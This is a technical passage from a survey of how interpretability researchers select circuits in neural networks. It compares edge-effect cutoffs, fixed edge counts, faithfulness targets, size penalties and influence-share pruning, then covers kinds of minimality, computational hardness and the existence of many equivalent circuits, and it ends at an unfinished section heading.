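Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are tests for a circuit that has already been proposed. To propose one, researchers usually use a program to score every edge or node in the network, then decide how many to keep. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual method as scoring the edges, ranking them by absolute score and keeping only the highest-ranked ones. It treats checking the result with further interventions as optional.

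Researchers choose which edges to include in a circuit in five main ways. They set a minimum effect for each edge, a fixed number of edges, a target score for the whole circuit, a penalty on the circuit's size, or a share of the network's total influence that the circuit must account for.

### A minimum effect for each edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the network's output. It begins with the whole network as the circuit. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with the value from a paired sentence that doesn't call for the behaviour. It then compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

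$$D(M\,\|\,\mathcal{C}) = \sum_w M(w)\,\ln\frac{M(w)}{\mathcal{C}(w)}$$

Here $M(w)$ and $\mathcal{C}(w)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next word $w$. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. ACDC permanently removes an edge $e$ if

$$D(M\,\|\,\mathcal{C}\setminus e) - D(M\,\|\,\mathcal{C}) < \tau$$

and otherwise keeps it. The cutoff $\tau$ is the extra divergence that the researcher will tolerate for dropping one edge.

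The rule is easier to follow in the ten-part network if we measure the loss in logit difference instead of divergence. A cutoff of 0.25 keeps the four largest parts and 87.5% of the logit difference. A cutoff of 0.05 keeps eight parts and 98.5%. The cutoff limits the loss from each removal but not the total loss. With a cutoff of 0.25, removing any one of the six dropped parts lowers the logit difference by at most 0.2, but removing all six lowers it by 0.5. In a network with a thousand parts that each contribute 0.004, the same cutoff would remove every part and the whole logit difference.

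The researcher chooses $\tau$ before the run. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues show a circuit found with $\tau = 0.0575$ that contains nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. For a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, they used 0.01585 and found 68 of about 32,000 edges. For a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they used 0.095 and found 34 edges, close to the 37 in the circuit others had found by hand. These cutoffs aren't all on the same scale, because 0.0575 and 0.095 are divergences while 0.01585 is a difference in probability.

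Conmy and colleagues offer no rule for choosing $\tau$. When they compare ACDC with other methods, they try many values and check the results against known circuits. Someone studying a new behaviour has no such circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which also uses ACDC, picks a separate cutoff for each model and describes the choice as a balance between a smaller circuit and a closer match to the model.

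The sign of an edge's effect matters too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes ACDC as removing an edge when the absolute size of its effect is below the cutoff, but the original algorithm also removes an edge if doing so brings the circuit closer to its objective, however large the change. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the objective, ACDC failed to find the negative name movers at any cutoff, because removing those heads raises the score of the right answer.

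### A fixed number of edges

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which takes too long in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs of the model and one backward run, which computes slopes. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is what $u$ sends on the normal sentence, $z'_u$ is what it sends on the paired sentence, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The loss is the chosen measure with its sign reversed. The researcher ranks the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and keeps the top $n$.

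A slope can be misleading where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises in step with an edge's activity until the activity reaches 1, then stays flat, and the activity is 2 on the normal sentence and 0 on the paired one. Ablating the edge lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reduced this problem with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the two sentences. With five points, at activities of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimated effect is 0.8.

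Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for six tasks in GPT-2 small, and went up to 2,000 when none of those was faithful. They aimed for circuits that contained 1 to 2% of the model's edges (about 325 to 650) and recovered at least 85% of its performance. They ranked edges by absolute score because ranking by signed score would give better performance but discard the parts that work against the right answer. Adding edges with a greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges.

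A fixed $n$ limits how much a person has to read, but it does not reflect how much each edge contributes. The top five parts of the ten-part network supply 92.5% of the logit difference. If the ten parts contributed 0.4 each, any five would supply 50%, and there would be no reason to choose one set of five over another.

Errors in the estimates matter most near the cutoff. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and kept the top 20, the same number as in its reference list. Attribution patching found 19 of the 20. It missed a head that detects repeated names, which ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by the estimate. A correction that also uses the curvature of the loss moved the head up to 12th. A drop of 20 places within a longer list would not have changed the circuit.

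Some recent work leaves the number of parts in a circuit open. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank parts using gradients from several paraphrases of a prompt, so they don't need paired sentences. They define the circuit at any budget $K$ as the first $K$ parts of the ranking, and judge the ranking by how quickly the model's behaviour changes as $K$ grows. Their ten highest-ranked heads for the indirect-object task all belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which is good evidence for the top of the ranking. But the other 16 heads in that circuit rank lower, so the result gives no reason to stop at ten.

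### A target score for the whole circuit

A researcher can add edges from the top of the ranking until the circuit's faithfulness reaches a chosen level, instead of choosing the number of edges. In the ten-part network, an 80% target keeps three parts, which supply exactly 3.2 of the 4.0, and a 95% target keeps six.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines circuit size as the first number of edges at which faithfulness reaches a target of 85% or more, and reports the size at several targets to avoid relying on any one. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) counts the edges needed to match the full model's output to within a set error, and also varies that error.

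A target is easier to interpret than a cutoff on single edges because it describes the whole circuit, but its meaning depends on the score. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) count a circuit as sufficient if it keeps more than 90% of the model's accuracy, but they don't justify the 90% figure. In the ten-part network, where any single part is enough to put "Mary" ahead, a circuit would need one part to meet a 90% target if the score is accuracy and five if it is the logit difference.

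Parts that work against the right answer cause another problem, because adding them lowers the circuit's score. Suppose a network has four parts with effects of 2.4, 2.0, −1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 4.0. If we add them in order of absolute size, the score goes from 60% to 110%, then down to 80%, then up to 100%. If we stop when the score first reaches 85%, the circuit has two parts, but adding the third would bring the score back below 85%. The point where the score first reaches the target is therefore a weak guide to circuit size unless the score stays near the target afterwards.

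### A price on size

The methods so far score edges and then cut the list. Researchers can also have an optimiser choose the circuit, by minimising a total such as

$$D(M\,\|\,\mathcal{C}) + \lambda\,|\mathcal{C}|$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of parts in the circuit and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. Every part gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that blends its normal activity with its replacement value. Training adjusts all the masks together, and at the end the program rounds each of them to 0 or 1.

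The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy can be given up for each part removed. In the ten-part network, if the loss is the missing logit difference, a part is worth keeping only when it contributes more than $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 0.25$ keeps the same four parts as a cutoff of 0.25. In a real network, the researcher can't tell in advance how large a circuit a given $\lambda$ will produce. Conmy and colleagues tested a method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, at 32 values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250.

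Subnetwork Probing masks nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* masks edges instead, and reports circuits in GPT-2 with fewer than half as many edges as those found by earlier methods. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes down to single neurons, and reports that many neurons are irrelevant even inside heads and layers that coarser methods identify as important. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines attribution scores with learned masks, and reports that this keeps the S-inhibition heads, which other methods often miss. The hybrid method requires choosing two settings, because the pruning step never considers edges that the attribution step discards.

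### A share of total influence

Anthropic uses a different rule for its attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLP layers with sparse features and graph how the model processed one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the parts of the MLP outputs that the features don't explain. Each edge measures how much one node contributed to another, with attention held fixed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

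Pruning begins by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of edge weights, the strength of a path is the product of its weights, and the total over all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is its total effect on the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. The program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

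Ameisen and colleagues show how different settings change the graph for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. Their "completeness" score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, so it differs from the completeness tests of Wang and Marks.

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
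| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

Raising the cutoff from 70% to 80% adds about 2 nodes for each 0.01 gain in completeness. Going from 80% to 90% adds about 6, and from 90% to 95% about 25. The gain per node shrinks steadily, so the table shows no natural cutoff at 80%. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice "arbitrary" and say they set it by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Other researchers have adopted the rule along with Anthropic's software. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for example, selects nodes by a cumulative influence cutoff before grouping them into concepts.

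The simplified diagrams that accompany the graphs leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as one that marks a prompt as a maths problem, and that they deliberately don't measure whether the diagrams are sufficient. This is a sensible way to treat background conditions, but whoever draws the diagram decides what to omit, and that decision isn't quantified.

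Influence also differs from effect size. In the earlier example, part A has a net effect of only 0.01 because it makes part B add 0.50 to the logit difference and part C subtract 0.49. Influence adds the strengths of the two paths without letting them cancel, so A would rank at least as high as B or C if it supplied all of their input. As a result, parts that account for 80% of the influence don't necessarily account for 80% of the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and found that influence predicted the effects better than a feature's activity or its direct edge to the output did, though it doesn't measure those effects directly.

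### The ten parts under each rule

| Rule | Setting | Parts kept | Share of logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum effect | 0.25 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Minimum effect | 0.05 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Fixed number | 5 | 5 | 92.5% |
| Target score | 80% | 3 | 80% |
| Target score | 95% | 6 | 95% |
| Price on size | 0.25 per part | 4 | 87.5% |
| Share of influence | 80% | 3 | 80% |

Every rule here keeps the top of the same ranking, so each rule can produce any circuit that another produces, given a suitable setting. The choice of rule only determines which quantity the researcher fixes and which ones follow from it. This equivalence depends on every contribution being positive and the contributions being additive.

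### When effects do not add up

In the three-part network with output $3 \times \max(A, B) + C$, single ablations show an effect only for C. A one-part circuit chosen by that ranking is therefore C, which outputs 1 instead of the full network's 4. ACDC does better because the parts it drops stay removed while it tests the rest. If it tests A first, it drops A and then has to keep B. The resulting circuit, {B, C}, matches the full network's output, but ACDC would have returned {A, C} if it had tested B first.

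Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads could trigger the output. ACDC recovered one head, Subnetwork Probing recovered one head plus some unnecessary parts, and a method that ranks heads by gradients recovered neither.

Parts that only work together cause the opposite error. If the output is $3 \times \min(A, B) + C$ and A, B and C all equal 1, ablating A lowers the output by 3, as does ablating B, and ablating C lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 7, but the full output is only 4. A circuit containing only the top-ranked part outputs 0, while one containing the top two gives 75% of the full output.

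Even when contributions to the logit difference add up, their effects on the divergence don't. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next words in the ten-part network, and ACDC runs with its usual divergence and a cutoff of 0.01. Removing the part worth 0.6 from the intact network raises the divergence by 0.004. Removing the same part after the seven smaller ones raises the divergence by 0.021, because the model's confidence in "Mary" has already fallen. ACDC therefore keeps three parts if it tests them from smallest to largest, but only two if it tests them from largest to smallest, because it then drops the 0.6 part before the smaller ones. Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC tests the edges into a node as a setting of the algorithm, and report one case where it affected their results.

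In real models, ranking edges can give very different results from removing them step by step. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits built by ranking edges with integrated gradients recovered 2 to 15% of the accuracy of models larger than 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. Interactions between edges may explain part of that gap, but errors in the estimated scores may also contribute, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Hanna and colleagues warn that scoring each edge independently may be less accurate than ACDC even when the scores are exact.

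### Circuits of 200 edges in models that grade text

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, justify the size of their circuits better than most. They studied why a language model that grades text may rate two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity but answer "No" when asked whether they are similar. They used five models and five tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity and restaurant reviews.

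For each task, they paired prompts that deserved opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They ranked edges with a version of attribution patching that treats the same connection at different tokens as separate edges. They then ran the model on one prompt, set the top-ranked edges to their values from the other prompt, and measured how much of the gap between the two average ratings the model recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap for the median pair. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task, so 200 edges is about one in 7,300.

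The number of edges needed to recover the gap varied a lot by model and task. Gemma-3-12B recovered 96% of the gap with 25 edges on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 95% with 100 edges on grammar. Gemma-3-27B recovered the whole gap with only five edges when judging the quality of chatbot answers, but Gemma-3-12B recovered almost nothing on that task or on reviews, even with 200 edges. Llama-3.1-8B reached only about 40% on reviews, and its score then fell as Feldhus and colleagues added more edges.

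They compared these circuits with random sets of edges, which stayed near zero in every combination. This rules out that restoring any 200 edges would be enough. But it is a weak test of where the circuit ends, because most of the 1.46 million edges probably do very little, and a random sample of 200 would seldom contain a working path from the input to the output. A harder comparison would use the edges ranked 201 to 400. If those also recovered much of the rating, the ranking would separate important edges from unimportant ones, but the cut at 200 would not mark the end of the mechanism.

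Feldhus and colleagues also use the cutoff to sort parts of the model by function. They trace one circuit for giving a rating and another for giving a yes-or-no answer, and treat whatever the two share as the part that does the judging. With 200 edges in each circuit for the grammar task, 17 heads in Gemma-3-12B appear in at least one circuit. Three are in both, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. A head whose strongest edge ranks 190th for one format and 210th for the other would count as specific to the first, although the model uses it for both.

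## Smallest circuits and the cost of finding them

One way to avoid a cutoff on effect size or number of edges is to define the circuit as the smallest set of parts that can perform the task. A part would belong because the set could not perform the task without it, whatever its effect size.

But someone still has to decide how well a circuit must perform to count as doing the job. In the ten-part network, a higher target score meant a larger circuit. GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern on the indirect-object task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a circuit with three edges that picks the right name in 86.7% of sentences, one with eleven edges that picks it in over 90%, and two with more than a thousand edges each that pick it every time.

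In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) pruned a 31-neuron network that reads handwritten digits, requiring the circuit's score for the right digit to stay within a tolerance of the full network's score. A tolerance of 0.5 left 22.0 neurons on average, 2.0 left 15.8, and 3.0 left 12.3. For another network, which helps steer a taxiing aircraft, they set the tolerance at the network's own typical error, because a larger gap would let the circuit stray further from the truth than the network does. This is a good way to choose a tolerance, but it requires a true value to measure error against, which a language model's logit difference doesn't have.

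### Four kinds of minimality

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) distinguished three meanings of "smallest" for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, and Hadad and colleagues added a fourth. All four assume that a test of faithfulness has already been chosen.

- A circuit is *cardinally minimal* if it passes the test and no circuit with fewer parts passes. This is the smallest circuit in the ordinary sense.
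- It is *subset-minimal* if it passes and no smaller circuit inside it passes.
- It is *locally minimal* if it passes, and removing any single part makes it fail.
- It is *quasi-minimal* if it passes, and there is at least one part whose removal makes it fail.

Each kind on the list also satisfies the definitions below it, provided that the empty circuit fails the test.

In the three-part network with output $3 \times \max(A, B) + C$, suppose the circuit has to output 4. The circuits {A, C} and {B, C} both do this, and no single part does, so both are smallest circuits. The strictest definition therefore doesn't determine whether A or B belongs. The whole network is only quasi-minimal, because removing C breaks it but removing either A or B alone does not.

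A subset-minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest one. In the ten-part network, the smallest circuit that meets a requirement of 3.5 has four parts, but another subset-minimal circuit that meets it has eight.

Hadad and colleagues use a network of six parts and two inputs, each 0 or 1, to distinguish the remaining kinds. Part 1 copies the second input, parts 2 and 3 each copy the first, parts 4 and 5 each indicate whether the inputs differ, and part 6 is always 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of parts are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals the second input.

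| Circuit | Smallest | Subset-minimal | Locally minimal | Quasi-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parts 2 and 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parts 1 and 6 | No | No | No | Yes |

For the last row, Hadad and colleagues give parts 1 to 5 instead. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so this circuit is locally minimal too.

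The circuits in the top two rows have no part in common, although both compute the second input exactly.

### Removing parts one at a time, or half at a time

The simplest search works much like ACDC, going through the network once and dropping each part that the circuit can do without. A single pass can keep a part that later becomes unnecessary. Suppose that part R adds 1 to the output, Q would add another 1, and P blocks Q, so the network's output is 1. If the search tries removing P first, the output rises to 2 and P stays. The search then drops Q, since removing it leaves the output at 1, and P no longer has anything to block. The search ends with {P, R}, although R alone would also output 1.

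Repeating the pass until no more parts can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of parts.

A binary search needs far fewer checks. It puts the parts in a list and tries removing the first half. If the remaining circuit still works, it tries removing more, and if not, fewer, halving the range each time. It stops when it finds a part whose removal breaks the circuit, although removing all the parts before it does not. That part is indispensable to the remaining circuit, and quasi-minimality requires only one such part.

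| Search | Checks for $n$ parts | Checks for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ | 15 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass | $n$ | 32,491 | Quasi-minimal at some point during the pass |
| Repeated passes | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ | Up to 528 million | Locally minimal |

Quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee. With a requirement of 3.5, a binary search through the ten-part network takes three checks. It returns the four largest parts if the list goes from smallest to largest, but all ten if the order is reversed, because removing the first part, worth 1.6, would leave the network below the requirement.

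### When a larger circuit does worse

A single pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Suppose the search keeps a part because the circuit fails without it. Under a monotonic test, removing more parts can't turn a failing circuit into a passing one, so the part stays necessary whatever the search removes later.

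Parts that work against the right answer break this condition. In the earlier four-part network, adding the part worth −1.2 lowered the circuit's score from 110% to 80% of the full score.

Pairs that cancel cause a different problem. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that adds three terms, two of which are equal and opposite. Removing either of these two alone changes the output, so even repeated passes keep both, although removing them together would change nothing. The search still returns the whole network no matter how many such pairs are added.

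GPT-2 small also appears to violate the condition. The three-edge circuit in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to a head in a late layer, then to the output. Zeroing all three edges in the full model cuts its accuracy on the indirect-object task to 31%. The task's sentences come in two forms, with the names in different orders, so accuracy on at least one form is 31% or lower. But the search, run on each form separately, found working circuits that use fewer than 3.5% of the network's edges and none of these three. For at least one form, then, a small circuit works but the full model without the three edges does not, even though it contains that circuit.

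Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by making the test stricter. A circuit passes only if its output stays within the tolerance for all values of the omitted parts in a range that includes their normal values. Adding a part to a passing circuit fixes that part at a value the test already allowed, so the larger circuit also passes. The proof also assumes that the omitted parts can take their values in any combination, which is a strong assumption for a layered network, where the activity of early parts largely determines that of later ones.

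Checking a range of values takes much more computation than checking examples. For each network, Hadad and colleagues ran one pass with an ordinary check on a few sample inputs and another with a verifier, a program that proves a bound for every input in a small neighbourhood of the samples. They then counted how many of the ordinary circuits stayed within the tolerance across that neighbourhood.

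| Network | Parts | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held up | Verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second each. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so most of the ordinary ones lacked only a few parts that mattered on nearby inputs.

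### What it takes to find the smallest

If the test is monotonic, blocking sets can also be used to find a smallest circuit. A blocking set is a set of parts whose removal from the full network makes the network fail the test. In the three-part network with a required output of 4, C is a blocking set by itself, and so are A and B together. Any circuit that passes must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of parts that does so is a smallest circuit. In this network, a smallest circuit consists of C and either A or B.

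Listing every blocking set is impractical, so Hadad and colleagues listed only those with up to three members in the 31-neuron digit network, where there are at most 4,991 candidates. A partial list gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs, the circuit found in a single pass matched that limit, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. The same search over GPT-2 small's edges would involve nearly 6 trillion candidates.

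Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a smallest circuit in a multilayer perceptron is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, no method can solve every instance in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, though a clever search might still be fast on some instances. Some versions of the problem are harder still. On similar assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of parts of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it the researcher chooses. Limiting features such as the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty, and counting the circuits that qualify is also hard.

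The three-part network suggests why. A larger version could have many groups like A and B, each needing one working member, with some parts belonging to several groups. Finding the smallest circuit then means finding the fewest parts that include a member of every group, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze than the hardest network of its size. Adolfi and colleagues also show that it is always tractable to find a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one part is guaranteed to be indispensable, but finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general.

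### How many circuits do the job

Even a search with unlimited computing power might find many circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that got every test case right with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labeled as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activity.

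As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (a circuit together with a labelling) rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. These figures are lower limits, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

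Many of the 85 circuits probably consist of a smaller circuit plus harmless extra parts, so the count overstates how many could be the smallest. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one extra node.

Redundancy on this scale also occurs outside toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 small for a second indirect-object circuit while penalising any edge the first had used. Both circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty such circuits had only eleven edges in common. Those eleven alone reach over 90% accuracy, so the circuits differ much less in their most important edges than the small overlap suggests.

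The test was also lenient, because it required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. Among circuits found by training a mask over edges, the least similar pair overlapped by 6% when training rewarded only the right name, and by 34% when it rewarded matching the model's full list of probabilities.

ACDC has a similar problem even when no one deliberately searches for alternatives. Changing the order in which it tested the heads within each layer, at the same cutoff, produced circuits that averaged 353 edges. Only 174 edges were in every circuit, and 608 were in at least one.

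### Several circuits or one boundary

One reply is to accept them all. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes a similar view of 75 circuits from five Pythia language models. In its main task, a model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare tokens contained different edges from those found with common ones, but the extra edges helped with both kinds of token. To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the paper also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different parts, and the tests distinguished between them. The paper recommends treating the circuits for one behaviour as interchangeable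 members of a class.

On this reply, parts fall into three groups rather than inside or outside a single boundary. In the three-part network, C is in every smallest circuit, A and B are each in one of the two, and a useless fourth part would be in none. This grouping is a fact about the network once someone has fixed the test, but it doesn't settle whether A is in the mechanism.

The union would include both A and B, which seems right if both are active when the network runs normally. In larger networks the union grows quickly. The twenty circuits for the indirect-object task together cover 7,382 edges, about 23% of those in GPT-2 small. In the ten-part network, as with Strevens's minimal explanations, the union includes all ten parts if a circuit only has to put "Mary" ahead.

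*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead suggests keeping the edges that most runs select, which is another cutoff. In its copying task, the core shared by most token frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. But if half the runs on the three-part network returned {A, C} and half returned {B, C}, only C would appear in most runs, and C alone outputs 1 out of 4.

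A further criterion might pick out one circuit. The subset test of completeness that Wang and colleagues proposed does so in the three-part network, because it rejects {A, C} and {B, C} and leaves only the whole network. But the test can also favour the wrong change to a circuit. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that removing parts can make an incomplete circuit complete, and that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal even when a smaller circuit also meets all three criteria. The network with the blocker P illustrates their first point. The circuit {P, R} is incomplete because removing P from the full network lets Q act and raises the output to 2, while removing P from the circuit leaves the output at 1. Dropping P from the circuit makes it complete, because the test removes only parts that are in the circuit and so no longer removes P.

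Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models work in the same way without relying on a single circuit or algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that shouldn't matter, then check whether the variants' internal activity is as similar between the two models as within each one. On the indirect-object task, similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. But they chose which parts to alter using circuits that other researchers had already found, so the comparison still depends on which parts those researchers included in the circuits.

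## How much a circuit changes when the cutoff changes

Every circuit depends on a cutoff, a measure and some data. The cutoff determines how many parts to keep. The measure, which includes the score, the units and the values that replace ablated activity, determines how much each part seems to matter. The data are the prompts that researchers use to find and test the circuit. Two published circuits for the same behaviour may differ in all three, which makes it hard to say why they disagree. Four studies from 2026 vary some of these factors while holding others fixed.

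### Changing the cutoff

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares two versions of GPT-2 small, both made by training the released model further on the same billion tokens of web text. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which an algorithm kept altering the numbers that represent the input tokens, within a limit, to make the model's predictions as bad as possible, and the model learned to predict well anyway. Both versions choose the right name on more than 99% of indirect-object prompts, so a difference in skill can't explain a difference in circuit size.

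The study ranked all 32,491 edges with integrated gradients and tested circuits of increasing size, starting with one edge. The table gives the smallest size tested at which faithfulness reached each target. The last two columns are for the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a second year so that it is later than the first.

| Target | Indirect object, ordinary | Indirect object, adversarial | Greater-than, ordinary | Greater-than, adversarial |
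|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 128 | 128 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 128 | 128 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 128 | 128 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 256 | 256 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

On the indirect-object task, which model has the smaller circuit depends on the target. The ordinary model's circuit is smaller at 70%, the two models tie at 80% and 85%, and the adversarially trained model's circuit is smaller above 85%.

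The ordinary model's faithfulness is 0.87 at 1,000 edges and only 0.91 at 8,000. A researcher who asks for 85% will report a circuit containing 3% of the network's edges, and one who asks for 95% will report half the network. On the greater-than task, moving from 85% to 95% makes the ordinary model's circuit about sixty times larger. (The adversarially trained model is worse at that task, so the two greater-than columns aren't a fair comparison between models.)

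The definition of circuit size also affects the result. On the indirect-object task, the adversarially trained model reaches a faithfulness of 0.97 at 2,000 edges but drops to 0.92 at 4,000, probably because some of the added edges work against the right answer. If we define circuit size as the smallest size from which faithfulness stays above 0.95, that model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

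The gap at 95% is fairly solid by the study's own definition. The study tested no sizes between 8,000 and 16,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the true difference could be smaller than eightfold, but it is at least fourfold. Three more adversarially trained models and a pair trained on different web text gave the same ordering at 90% and 95%. But every circuit came from the same 200 prompts, so the study can't show how much the sizes would change with other prompts.

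Researchers who need a single circuit have to pick one point on such a curve. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had no previously found circuit to guide the choice. In its main task, the model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to supply the sixth. For each of five Pythia models, the researchers ran ACDC at 11 cutoffs between 0.01 and 0.000001 and plotted each circuit's size against its divergence from the full model. They dropped a cutoff if another one gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the model. From the rest, they kept cutoffs whose circuits had at least 80% of the model's accuracy, a divergence below 0.5 and a size within the range they expected for that model. A human reviewer then chose one of the remaining cutoffs for each model.

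This is more careful than picking a number without explanation, but the procedure partly assumes the circuit size that the researchers then report. They also checked the next lower and next higher cutoffs, each of which differs by a factor of about 2.5.

| Model | Edges at the lower cutoff | Edges at the chosen cutoff | Edges at the higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 590 | 436 | 295 |
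| Pythia-160M | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 |
| Pythia-410M | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,425 | 939 | 551 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 |

Each step in the cutoff changes the size of the circuit by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, and nothing in the table shows that the mechanism ends at the middle column. The cutoff had much less influence on how well circuits transferred. The researchers divided each circuit's accuracy on prompts made of rarer or more common words by its accuracy on the original mixed prompts, and this ratio changed by at most 5.5 percentage points between neighbouring cutoffs. The ratio can stay the same while both accuracies fall, so this result is evidence about transfer but little evidence of which edges belong in the circuit.

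### Changing the measure

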